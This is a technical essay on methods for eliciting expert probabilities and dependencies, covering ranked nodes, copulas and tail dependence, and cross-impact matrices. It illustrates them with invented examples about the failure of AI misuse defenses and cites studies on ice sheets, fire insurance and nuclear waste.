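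Ranked nodes suit variables with ordered levels, such as "very low" to "very high". Suppose the filter's vulnerability depends on the attackers' capability, the gaps in its training data and the workload of its maintainers, and that all four variables have five levels. A full table for the vulnerability needs 500 probabilities. With ranked nodes, the experts instead give each parent a weight and say how much uncertainty about the vulnerability remains when the parents' levels are known.

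The analyst places the five levels at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If capability is very high (0.9), workload medium (0.5) and data gaps low (0.3), and capability counts three times as much as each of the others, the weighted average is 0.7, or "high". A bell curve centered on 0.7 spreads the probability over the neighboring levels. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the vulnerability is high with probability 0.68, and medium or very high with probability 0.16 each.

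A weighted average poorly describes a system that a single weakness can defeat. For example, if the attackers' capability is very high but workload and data gaps are both very low, the weighted average is 0.58, which counts as "medium". But an expert may believe that sufficiently capable attackers would get through even when workload and data gaps are low. For this reason, some versions of the method use a weighted maximum instead, but the experts have to notice the problem before they can choose such a version.

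### Networks of continuous quantities

Some variables, such as the number of successful attacks in a year, have too many possible values for a table. In a non-parametric Bayesian network, experts give a distribution for each variable and a rank correlation for each arrow, and a copula combines these into a joint distribution. For a variable with ten parents, experts give ten correlations instead of filling in a table with a row for every combination of the parents' values.

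Most of those correlations are conditional. Suppose successful attacks, meaning those that get past the filter, depend on AI capability and staff workload. The first arrow, from capability, needs the ordinary rank correlation between capability and successful attacks. For the second, from workload, the expert has to judge how strongly workload and successful attacks would be correlated if capability stayed the same. Experts can choose any value between −1 and 1 for each arrow without contradicting their other answers, which isn't true when they fill in a matrix of ordinary correlations. But the method usually assumes that a conditional correlation is equally strong at every level of capability, which would be wrong if workload mattered only once attackers became fairly capable.

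The questions are also hard to answer, as the large errors in the air-pollution experiment showed. Continuous networks reduce the number of judgments much more than they reduce the difficulty of each one.

### Grouping causes that interact

In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences* (2025), Drury and colleagues propose a compromise between full tables and the assumption that every cause acts separately. Experts sort the causes into groups. Causes within a group can interact in any way, but the groups act independently of each other.

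For the company's filter, the experts would put the jump and the theft in one group and the faulty update in another. They would give four failure probabilities for the first group: 0.05 with neither cause, 0.60 with the jump alone, 0.43 with the theft alone and, say, 0.90 with both. They would give one for the update, 0.2. If the groups combine as in noisy-OR, the probability of failure with all three causes is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. This method requires five answers, one more than leaky noisy-OR, and accounts for the interaction between the jump and the theft, which leaky noisy-OR leaves out.

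In *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks*, Drury and colleagues compared grouping with four simpler shortcuts. They took a published network on heart disease, with probabilities learned from 205,087 health records, and tried to reproduce its table for anxiety. That table has 24 rows, one for each combination of depression, high blood pressure, sex and length of sleep. The last column below divides their total error by the 24 rows.

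| Shortcut | Assumption | Probabilities needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The least important parent has no effect | 12 | 0.027 |
| Divorcing | Two parents act only through one combined variable | 8 | 0.021 |
| Simple canonical model | All parents act through one yes/no variable | 2 | 0.053 |
| Independent causes | Each parent acts separately | 9 | 0.023 |
| Grouped causes | Groups of parents act separately | 14 | 0.015 |

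Grouping was the most accurate method but used the most probabilities. Divorcing seems to offer the best balance between accuracy and the number of probabilities needed. In Drury and colleagues' figures, it scored better than independent causes and needed one fewer probability, although they write that independent causes scored better.

These errors are lower limits, because a computer chose the best structure and probabilities for each shortcut using the correct table, which no panel of experts would have. Anxiety was also rare in many rows, so an error of 0.02 could be large relative to the true value. For AI defenses, the most useful finding is probably that experts can do much of the simplifying by saying in words which causes interact. That is easier than estimating the probability of a failure under three conditions at once.

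### A common cause that nobody drew

The most serious mistake in a network is usually a missing variable. If the company's experts don't think of the jump, they will draw three unconnected defenses, each with a failure probability of 0.16. Every number they give is correct, but the network's probability that all three fail is 0.004, less than a tenth of the correct 0.043. Readers can't see the mistake in the diagram, because it looks the same whether the experts checked for a link or forgot to.

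The leak doesn't solve this problem, because each defense has its own leak for its unlisted causes and the network treats the leaks as independent. Suppose the 0.05 for each defense comes from one source, such as a single administrator account that can switch off all three. Each defense still fails with probability 0.6 after a jump and 0.05 otherwise, so none of the elicited probabilities change. But the probability that all three fail doubles, from 0.043 to 0.087. The 0.05 seemed hardly to matter in the sensitivity analysis, but that holds only if the three leaks are independent.

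Experts can't list every shared cause, but they can add a variable for the ones they haven't thought of. Werner and colleagues point out that risk analysts already do this when the underlying causes of joint failures are too varied to model individually. If the company's experts give "something else that defeats all three defenses" a probability of 0.01, the probability of a triple failure rises from 0.043 to 0.053. The 0.01 is little more than a guess, but leaving the variable out assumes a probability of zero, which is also a guess.

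### Feedback loops

A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, which is a path of arrows that leads from a variable back to itself, but AI threats have many loops. When a filter fails, attackers share the trick that worked, more of them try it, and the filter fails again. Failures also lead the company to repair the filter, which makes the next failure less likely.

Experts can represent a loop by giving each variable a copy for every period, which makes the diagram a dynamic Bayesian network. The arrow then runs from this year's filter failure to next year's, and no path leads back in time. Suppose that without a jump the filter fails with probability 0.05 in an ordinary year and 0.15 in the year after a failure, because attackers spread the trick faster than the company can respond. The probability that it fails two years in a row is then 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, three times what it would be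 if the years were independent. If the company repaired the filter faster than attackers spread the trick, the 0.15 would instead be below 0.05, and repeated failures would be rarer than under independence.

Adding time gives the filter two parents, the jump and its own state a year earlier, so experts must estimate four probabilities for it instead of two. They can use the same four for every later year if they think the relationship will stay the same, but that is doubtful when attackers and defenders are both getting better AI. Yearly steps may also be too long, because attackers may share a trick within hours and the network would miss everything that happens between the first failure and the repair.

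## Can experts judge whether extreme outcomes coincide?

In a network of continuous quantities, experts give a rank correlation for each arrow, and the copula determines everything else about how the quantities depend on each other. The choice of copula makes little difference in ordinary years, but it can make a large difference in the years that worry planners most, when two losses are both far above normal.

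### From losses to percentiles

To build a copula, an analyst first replaces each quantity with its percentile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-enabled cyberattacks cost hospitals $90 million and banks $2 billion next year, and that an expert's distributions put these losses at the 80th and 85th percentiles. That year is a point on a square, 80 percent of the way across and 85 percent of the way up. When many possible years are plotted this way, the copula describes how dense the points are in each part of the square. The points spread evenly if the losses are independent, but crowd into the top right corner if very bad years for hospitals are usually very bad years for banks.

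The copula contains no dollar amounts, so the expert can revise the distribution of bank losses without changing the copula. Sklar's theorem guarantees that every joint distribution consists of a separate distribution for each quantity and a copula. *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence* (Zhang and Shields, 2018) notes that the copula is unique if the quantities are continuous. Losses from biological attacks aren't continuous. If an expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no attack next year, every percentile of the loss up to the 90th is zero, so the analyst has to ask about losses above some large threshold.

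### One correlation, two kinds of extreme year

Two copulas can have the same rank correlation but differ greatly in how often extreme outcomes coincide. For example, a normal copula with correlation 0.5 has a Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, of (2/π) arcsin(0.5) = 1/3. The Gumbel copula, which some analysts use for insurance losses, has a tau of 1 − 1/θ, where θ is its only parameter, so setting θ to 1.5 also gives 1/3.

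Under this Gumbel copula, both losses stay below percentile p with probability p^1.587, where 1.587 is 2 to the power 1/θ. If one loss is above percentile p, the other is also above it with probability (1 − 2p + p^1.587)/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, this is 0.0218/0.05, or 0.44. The normal copula has no such simple formula, but numerical calculation gives 0.24. The table repeats the comparison for other percentiles.

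| If one loss exceeds its | Probability that the other exceeds its own, if independent | Normal copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90th percentile | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The median question has the same answer under both copulas, so it can't help an analyst choose between them. But both losses exceed their 99th percentiles in the same year about once in 770 years under the normal copula and once in 240 under the Gumbel. The Gumbel copula still has the same tau as the normal because low losses coincide less often under it. If one loss is in its lowest 5 percent, the other is too with probability 0.17 under the Gumbel copula and 0.24 under the normal.

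Tail dependence is the tendency of two quantities to be extreme at the same time. Statisticians measure it by the value that these conditional probabilities approach as the threshold rises. That value is 0.41 for this Gumbel copula and zero for a normal copula at any correlation below 1. An analyst who uses the normal copula by default therefore assumes that the more extreme one loss is, the less likely the other is to match it. The last row of the table shows that this assumption is still far from independence.

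Collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong choice of copula. Zhang and Shields estimated a property of a glass-fiber material from increasing amounts of data. Their estimate approached the true value when they let the data guide the choice of copula, but stayed biased when they assumed independence or a normal copula.

### Asking about several thresholds

The most direct way to learn the shape of the dependence is to ask the expert to fill in a column of the table above. Werner and colleagues describe plotting the answers beside the curves of several candidate copulas, choosing a likely match by eye, and then testing the fit. Several of these researchers were still developing this approach in 2017.

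Candidate copulas are easiest to tell apart at extreme thresholds, but those thresholds are also the hardest for experts to judge. The normal and Gumbel copulas differ by 0.14 at the 90th percentile and by 0.29 at the 99th. An expert whose answers are typically off by 0.1 would often favor the wrong copula at the 90th percentile. The same error would lead to the wrong copula less often at the 99th, but errors there are probably larger because the expert expects such a loss only once in a century.

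An analyst who doesn't want to choose a copula family can use the copula closest to independence among those that fit the expert's answers, as in *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment*. This minimum-information copula gives a complete distribution even if the session stops early. Werner and colleagues trace the idea to Meeuwissen and Bedford, who used a rank correlation as the only input in 1997. Later versions ask the expert for the expected value of some function of the two quantities, which is easier to relate to something observable than a copula's parameter.

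But the minimum-information copula can badly underestimate joint extremes that the questions didn't cover. If the expert answers only the median question, with 0.67, the copula spreads the points evenly within each quarter of the square. When one loss is in its worst 5 percent, the other is too with probability 0.067, far below the 0.24 and 0.44 in the table. Adding an answer of 0.44 for the 95th percentile corrects this, but when one loss is in its worst 1 percent, the probability that the other is too is still only 0.09, compared with 0.42 under the Gumbel copula. The most extreme question should therefore be at least as extreme as the events the plan is meant to cover.

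### Adding up the causes

Arbenz and Canestraro (2012), in *Estimating Copulas for Insurance from Scarce Observations, Expert Opinion and Prior Information*, break the tail question into smaller ones. The expert first lists everything that could make one loss extreme, including causes with no precedent. Assuming that this loss is extreme, the expert then estimates the probability that each cause was responsible, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and how likely the other loss is to be extreme if each cause occurs. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cause and adding the results gives the probability that the second loss is extreme when the first is.

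In a hypothetical example, an expert considers next year's losses from cyberattacks and from AI-assisted biological attacks. Each loss counts as extreme if it exceeds the level that the expert thinks it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

| Cause of extreme cyber losses | Probability that it was responsible | Probability of extreme biological losses given the cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
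| Flaw in widely used software | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Jump in AI capability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Theft of a capable model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| War between major powers | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.205 |

The total is about four times the 0.05 that independence would give. The software flaw is unrelated to biology, but its entry in the third column is 0.05 rather than zero because extreme biological losses could still happen for other reasons. People often forget this when they reason from cause to effect. The expert never has to estimate how likely a theft or a war is, which is an advantage when there is no useful record of either.

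The method works only if the causes don't overlap. A theft during a war needs its own row, or the expert has to assign it to one of the existing rows. The list must also be complete, so it usually needs a row for "something else".

A less obvious assumption is that once the expert knows the cause, extreme cyber losses provide no further information about biological ones. Arbenz and Canestraro justify their sum by the law of total probability, but that law uses the probability of extreme biological losses given both the cause and the extreme cyber losses. A theft followed by extreme cyber losses makes extreme biological losses more likely than a theft alone does, because it suggests that the thieves can use the model and intend harm. If this raises the 0.40 in the table to 0.60, the total rises from 0.205 to 0.245. An analyst can avoid the problem by adding "and cyber losses are extreme" to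 the question.

The expert can also check the total by starting from the causes of extreme biological losses. Both losses have the same 5 percent chance of being extreme, so the calculation should give the same answer in either direction. If it gave 0.5 the second time, the expert would have to change some of the numbers.

Arbenz and Canestraro tried the method with four actuaries, who considered monthly fire losses to industrial buildings and to their tenants. The actuaries identified five causes of extreme building losses: one very large fire, many small unrelated fires, a series of arsons, terrorism and riots. Their totals for the chance that tenant losses would also be extreme were 40, 43.5, 55.5 and 74 percent. The actuary with the highest total gave a single large fire a 70 percent chance of being responsible and a 95 percent chance of causing extreme tenant losses. The actuary with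 the lowest gave 45 and 55 percent. This cause accounts for more than the whole difference between their totals, so the two could focus their discussion on it.

Arbenz and Canestraro then combined the four totals with 132 months of Danish fire losses and a starting estimate of 0.2. The starting estimate came from an American figure for ordinary correlation, which they acknowledge is a different measure. The result, 0.335 with a 90 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.43, was below all four actuaries' answers.

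This is only weak evidence that the actuaries overestimated. About seven of the 132 months can be in the worst 5 percent for each loss. The other months could still affect the estimate because Arbenz and Canestraro chose a Gumbel copula, in which one number sets both the overall correlation and the tail dependence. With another copula family, the same ordinary months could have implied different tail dependence.

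### More than two losses

For three or more quantities, analysts can build a vine, which is a set of copulas that each link two quantities. With cyber, biological and power-grid losses, one copula could link cyber and biological losses and another cyber and grid losses. A third would link biological and grid losses for a given level of cyber losses. Five quantities need ten copulas, and ten quantities need 45. Analysts can choose each copula freely without contradicting the others.

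Later questions are harder because they have more conditions. With five losses, the last question is about how two are related when the other three are at given levels. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) makes such questions easier by introducing hypothetical results one at a time and never withdrawing one, so the expert doesn't have to forget anything. After each result, the expert gives only a new median, because revising a whole range is harder. The session can end early if further results would no longer change the expert's predictions. But medians carry little information about extremes, so the tails depend mostly on the statistician's model.

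### Tail dependence between ice sheets

Bamber and colleagues (2019) kept the questions simpler by asking only about pairs. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, they estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica will add to sea level. At two-day workshops in the United States and Britain in 2018, twenty-two glaciologists judged three processes for each ice sheet: snow accumulation, surface run-off and the discharge of ice into the ocean.

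*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes the dependence questions and reanalyzes the answers. Aspinall and Cooke also worked on the original study. For each pair of processes they considered, the glaciologists gave the probability that one would exceed its median if the other did, and then the same for the 95th percentiles. For example, they judged how likely Greenland's run-off is to exceed its 95th percentile if Greenland's discharge does. To save time, they considered only 12 of the 36 possible pairs, namely every pair within an ice sheet and the pairs that match discharge from one ice sheet with discharge from another.

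Some glaciologists gave numbers and others preferred verbal labels. The analysts converted every answer to a scale with seven levels, which are widely spaced in the tail. "Independent" means a probability of 0.05 at the 95th percentile, but the next level up, "weak positive", means 0.3, which makes joint extremes six times as likely. A glaciologist who thought 0.1 was right had no suitable level.

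The table gives the ice sheets' combined contribution to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C, in millimeters relative to the rate of 2000–2010.

| | If independent | With the experts' dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 15 | 0 |
| Median | 483 | 436 |
| Mean | 589 | 587 |
| 95th percentile | 1,484 | 1,654 |
| Level with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded | 2,000 | about 2,600 |

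The mean hardly changes because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related. But when the parts rise and fall together, they offset each other less often, so very high and very low totals both become more likely. The 95th percentile rises by 11 percent. In the original study, Bamber and colleagues put the effect of dependence at roughly 15 percent. Both figures include the answers about medians and extremes, so tail dependence accounts for only part of the increase.

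Kurowicka and colleagues also report that dependence raises the probability of more than 2 meters from 0.01 to 0.048. The second number is hard to reconcile with the table, where the probability of exceeding 1,654 millimeters is 0.05. That would leave only 0.002 for values between 1,654 and 2,000 millimeters. A smooth curve through the last two rows gives a probability of about 0.03 for exceeding 2 meters, which would still be a threefold increase.

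How the analysts weighted the experts affected the 95th percentile even more than dependence did. They weighted the glaciologists by how well they answered test questions, and with dependence included, the 95th percentile was 1,654 millimeters. With equal weights and no dependence, it would have been 1,728 millimeters.

Arbenz and Canestraro seem to have elicited tail dependence from experts and used it to quantify a risk before Kurowicka and colleagues, who believe their own study was the first to do so. Arbenz and Canestraro used their actuaries' answers to estimate the total fire loss in the worst month out of a hundred at 188 million Danish kroner.

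### Conditions outside all experience

Neither study shows that experts judge tail dependence accurately. Nobody can check the glaciologists' forecasts of the ice sheets' contribution in 2100 until then, and there will be only one outcome to check them against. The glaciologists' weights came from test questions about single quantities, and in the air-pollution experiment, the participant who did best on such questions was among the worst at judging dependence.

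Experts' estimates will probably contain large errors. A loss at the 95th percentile comes once in twenty years, so an expert may see one or two in a career, and AI-enabled attacks haven't been around long enough to provide even that. Experience of ordinary years can also mislead. Two groups of attackers may have no connection in a normal year, yet both may succeed when a new type of attack appears that few defenses can stop. Werner, Bedford and Quigley write that terrorism in different regions can become linked in this way, or when groups learn from each other's successes. They also describe an opposite effect, where a group with scarce resources concentrates on one region and neglects another. An expert who has seen only ordinary years may not have seen either effect.

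Extreme cyber losses, like a first defense failure, are evidence that AI is more capable than the expert thought. An expert who attributes such losses only to bad luck will therefore underestimate tail dependence. A facilitator can counter this by asking, "If cyber losses were this high, what would you think you had been wrong about?"

The analyst's choices add further error. Kurowicka and colleagues picked copulas from five families based on the pattern of each expert's answers, and sometimes none fitted. One glaciologist's answers implied a 0.7 probability that Greenland's run-off would be extreme if its discharge was, but the fitted model gave 0.47. For another pair of processes, the fitted model reduced a different glaciologist's 0.7 to 0.24. Arbenz and Canestraro chose the Gumbel family themselves because they wanted a copula with tail dependence for large losses and none for small ones.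 Even for a single quantity, *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* found that projections for Antarctica depend considerably on how the analyst interprets the experts' answers, especially in the tails.

Planners can sometimes avoid choosing a copula. If a government wants to know how often its emergency services will face extreme cyber and biological losses in the same year, it only needs the experts' answer to the tail question. With the invented total of 0.205, that would happen about once in 100 years, compared with once in 400 if the losses were independent. Planners need a copula when the plan depends on the sum of several losses, as coastal defenses depend on the total sea-level rise from several ice sheets. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with at least two copula families that fit the experts' answers. If the decision depends on which family is used, the analyst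 should ask the experts about a more extreme threshold.

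## What does a cross-impact matrix add?

Questions about extreme losses link two threats at a time, but a planner may need to consider ten threats and defenses together. A cross-impact matrix is a table in which experts state how each event changes the chances of every other event. They have to consider every pair, including pairs that nobody would have connected with an arrow in a Bayesian network. The table can also record feedback, because it has separate cells for the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A.

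### From a game to a simulation

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the cross-impact method in 1966 and first used it in a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Each card described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program.

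Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, describes how a later version works. Experts first give each event an initial probability. Then, for every pair, they answer the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" The program uses the answers as follows:

1. It picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether the event happens.
2. It adjusts the odds of all the other events to reflect the result.
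3. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event.
4. It runs the whole sequence many times and counts how often each event happens.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has a probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, and a second event would raise its probability to 0.60, or odds of 3 to 2. The second event multiplies the odds by 4.5. Multiplying odds keeps the probability below 1 no matter how many other events raise it.

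To fill in a cross-impact matrix, experts must estimate 90 conditional probabilities for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon warns that they may tire before they finish.

### Which event came first?

Gordon illustrates the method with five events in the chemical industry. One is that chemists come to do much of their research on computers (probability 0.25), and another is that companies get declining returns from conventional research (0.20). In his matrix, the move to computers lowers the probability of declining returns to 0.05, while declining returns raise the probability of the move to computers to 0.50.

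These answers contradict each other as ordinary conditional probabilities. The first implies that both events happen with probability 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and the second implies 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, eight times as much. But both make sense if each describes what happens after the given event. Computers could make research more productive, and poor returns could push companies toward computers. The answer depends on which event comes first, which the question doesn't specify.

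The problem would not show up in the simulation's results. The simulation determines the outcomes of the events in random order, so with only these two events it would use each answer in half of the runs. The two events would then happen together with probability 0.056, close to the 0.05 expected if they were independent. The analyst would conclude that the events are almost unrelated, although one answer implies that they rarely occur together and the other that they often do.

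Random order also weakens the effects that experts describe. When Gordon assumed that the move to computers was certain, the program put the probability of declining returns at 0.13 instead of the stated 0.05. In about half of the runs, the program probably processed declining returns before the move to computers, so the move had no effect and the probability stayed at 0.20. The average of 0.20 and 0.05 is 0.125, close to the reported 0.13. The other results of his two tests fit the same explanation, so the program seems to have roughly halved every direct effect. An analyst who wants to know how the theft of an AI model would affect other risks should make the program process the theft first.

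The initial probabilities are ambiguous too. In early studies, experts judged each event on the assumption that none of the others happened, and the simulation added the others' influence. In many later studies, the experts' estimates already included that influence. Suppose a theft has a probability of 0.2, and an attack has a probability of 0.5 after a theft and 0.1 otherwise. The overall probability of an attack is then 0.18. If an expert gives 0.18 and the analyst treats it as the probability of an attack without a theft, the analyst will calculate 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.244, which counts the influence of theft twice.

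### Checking the answers against each other

Once everyone agrees that the questions concern ordinary probabilities over one period, an analyst can check the answers with arithmetic. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.3 that a capable model will be stolen next year, 0.2 that there will be a major AI-enabled attack on a power grid that year, and 0.5 that the attack will happen if the theft does. The probability of both is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of the theft given the attack must be 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, so an answer of 0.4 would be inconsistent with the other three.

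Gordon's own test would miss this conflict because it checks each conditional probability separately, against the range that the two initial probabilities allow. The probability of the attack given the theft can be anything from 0 to 0.67, and the probability of the theft given the attack can be anything from 0 to 1. Both answers pass, so the analyst has to compare them with each other to find the conflict.

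Changing any one of the four numbers is enough to remove the contradiction:

| Number changed | From | To | Probability of both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack given theft | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Theft given attack | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Theft | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attack | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.15 |

Only the expert can choose among these. Gordon counts what experts learn from such conflicts among the method's main benefits. He also admits that nobody has proved the method's underlying assumption, that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than the probabilities of single events.

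*Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) prevents this kind of contradiction by asking only one question about each pair of events: how many times more likely does one become if the other happens? In the example, the attack makes the theft 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 times as likely, and the theft makes the attack 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely. The ratio is always the same in both directions, so ten events need 45 answers instead of 90. The ratio also doesn't imply that one event causes the other, so their order no longer matters, but this loses information about what would happen if someone prevented the theft.

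### Correcting what experts said

A large matrix can contain more contradictions than experts have time to resolve. A computer can instead find the coherent probabilities closest to their answers, but there is more than one way to measure closeness. In the theft example, the two conditional answers imply joint probabilities of 0.15 and 0.08. If the analyst keeps the single-event probabilities fixed, minimizing the squared errors in the joint probability gives 0.115, while minimizing the squared errors in the two conditional probabilities gives a joint probability of 0.102. The expert's answers provide no reason to prefer either rule.

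*A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) uses the first kind of rule. Its program keeps the probability of each single outcome as stated and brings the joint probabilities of pairs as close as possible to the experts' answers. It also identifies the answers it changed most, so the experts can reconsider them.

They tried the method with a small panel from the Finnish military and research community, in a study of how 3D printing might affect Finland's armed forces by 2035. The panel chose 11 factors, such as the cost of printing and the military's access to design files, and gave each three possible outcomes. For related pairs, the panel scored how one outcome would change the probability of another, from −3 (a third as likely) to 3 (three times as likely).

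The panel made mistakes that are easy to miss. For example, it judged that stable growth in the printing industry would make at least one level of printing cost more likely and none less likely. That is impossible because the three levels cover every possibility and their probabilities must add up to 1.

The corrected matrix gave a 41 percent probability that printed spare parts would play only a minor role in both peace and crisis. It also gave printed parts almost no chance of becoming important if the military had very few design files, so Roponen and Salo advised starting to collect files soon. The study shows that the method can handle a problem with 177,147 combinations of outcomes, which took a laptop 3.9 seconds. But nobody can check before 2035 whether the probabilities are accurate.

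The program gains this speed by adding one factor at a time without revising the earlier ones, so the factors it adds first probably have more influence on the result. Fitting all the answers at once would avoid this problem, but workstations ran out of memory at tens of thousands of combinations.

### Pairs don't settle triples

Like a full set of pairwise correlations, even a complete and coherent matrix doesn't determine how often three defenses fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal training, a filter and a monitoring team each fail against an attack with probability 0.2, and that any two of them both fail with probability 0.08. Every conditional probability in the matrix is then 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. All three rows of this table fit that matrix:

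| All three fail | Exactly two fail | Exactly one fails | None fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

In the first row, the third defense always holds when the other two fail, so no attack gets through all three. In the last row, the third defense always fails when the other two do, so 8 percent of attacks get through. Any percentage in between is also possible. If the failures were independent, 0.8 percent of attacks would get through, but each pair of defenses would then fail together half as often as the experts said.

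A program that produces a single number needs a rule to fill this gap. One rule chooses the distribution closest to independence, as the minimum-information copula does, and puts the probability of a triple failure at 0.044. Roponen and Salo mention another, which chooses the distribution with the smallest squared differences from equal probabilities for every combination. This rule sounds just as neutral, but here it gives 0.08, the highest possible value.

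The gap grows with the number of factors. Eleven factors with three outcomes each have 177,147 possible combinations, but at most 495 pairwise ratios to determine their probabilities. Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, but expects that asking about them all would make the work far more complex. An analyst can still ask about the few triples that matter most. If the expert in the example says the monitoring team fails in 60 percent of cases where the training and the filter have both failed, the probability that all three fail is 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048.

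### Reporting the whole range

An analyst can also report every value the answers allow. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, had misgivings about how people used the method at the time and described which sets of probabilities are admissible. They suggested that bounds on the probability of several events happening together could replace the simulation.

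Salo and colleagues turned this idea into a method for risk assessment. Experts can give ranges instead of exact numbers, and each range rules out some of the possible joint distributions. An optimization program searches the remaining ones for the highest and lowest risk. Before each new question, it can also show the experts which answers would be consistent with their earlier ones.

Salo and colleagues illustrate the method with a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. Nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and cracks in the concrete, combine into 1,152 scenarios, each with its own probability that people would receive a radiation dose above the safety limit. They took the ranges from an existing Bayesian network, and they stress that the results don't show how safe the real site is.

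| Information used | Highest possible probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| Ranges for each factor alone | 0.576 |
| Also ranges for the dependence between linked factors | 0.571 |
| Also near-independence of six basic factors | 0.427 |

Information about how strongly the linked factors depend on each other barely changed the upper bound, even though some of the links were strong. A major earthquake, for example, made rapid decay of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. The bound fell much further when Salo and colleagues assumed that six factors, including the earthquake, were almost independent of each other, with ratios between 0.995 and 1.005 for every pair of their outcomes. Until then, the program could combine those six in whatever way gave the worst result.

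For AI threats, this suggests asking experts which events are unrelated as well as which are linked. But hardly anyone could justify claiming that the ratio for two groups of attackers is within half a percent of 1. Without such precise claims, the bounds will often stay wide, though planners can still make a decision if the whole range lies above or below the risk they will accept.

### Scores instead of probabilities

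Experts who don't trust themselves to estimate probabilities can use cross-impact balances, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006. The method originated at ZIRIUS, a research center in Stuttgart, whose page *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* recommends it for subjects that are too complex to reason through unaided and that people understand only qualitatively. Most applications are in energy, climate and sustainability.

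The analyst lists the factors and the states each can take. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or inhibits each state of another, usually from −3 to 3. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total score, given the states of the other factors.

The table gives invented scores for how three AI threats and a monitoring team that defends against all three influence each other. Each threat can be frequent or rare, and the team can work or fail. A frequent threat or failed defense in a row pushes the factor in the column toward "frequent" or "fails" by the score shown. For simplicity, a rare threat or working defense pushes equally hard in the opposite direction.

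| Influence of | On cyberattacks | On model theft | On biological attacks | On defense failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model theft | 1 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Biological attacks | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Defense failure | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |

If all three threats are frequent and the defense fails, the total for cyberattacks is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, which favors "frequent". The other totals are 3, 3 and 4, so the scenario is consistent. The opposite scenario, with rare threats and a working defense, is also consistent, but the other 14 combinations are not.

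The analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly move every factor to the state its total favors, leaving ties unchanged. If frequent cyberattacks are the only problem at the start, they become rare again at the first step. If the defense has also failed, model theft becomes frequent next, followed by biological attacks. Tracing these changes is probably the most useful thing the matrix adds for a planner, because it shows how one shared defense can determine whether trouble in one area spreads to the others.

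A cross-impact matrix is less useful for estimating risk. Suppose cyberattacks and thefts are frequent, the defense fails, but biological attacks stay rare. The total for biological attacks is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, which favors "frequent", so the method discards the scenario. But biological attacks may be rare for reasons unrelated to the other three factors, and the scores don't account for such reasons. The discarded scenario could easily be more probable than the one in which everything goes wrong.

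Salo and colleagues similarly object that analysts who consider only the consistent scenarios leave out the risk the others carry. In an example from Weimer-Jehle's 2006 paper, only three of 324 scenarios are consistent, and Salo and colleagues construct matrices with no consistent scenario. They concede that a study can avoid leaving out this risk by deliberately including dangerous scenarios and allowing for the ones it omits, but without probabilities it is hard to know whether the allowance is large enough.

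### Scenario studies of AI

Scored matrices seem to have had little use so far for AI threats. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used a simpler, related method to build a set of scenarios for advanced AI, which it finished in April 2025. Its team narrowed 25 factors to nine yes/no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether guardrails are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. It chose factors that were as causally independent as possible.

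Nine yes/no questions have 512 combinations of answers. CFG's team judged pairs and triplets of answers, discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical scenarios. Outside experts gave feedback. The team kept or discarded each combination without assigning scores or probabilities.

Excluding one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so each judgment matters a lot. CFG ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it expected AI to become a national security priority only once AI was accelerating its own development. But governments could start racing before anyone automates AI research, because they expect it to happen. As in Gordon's chemical industry example, the judgment depends on which event comes first.

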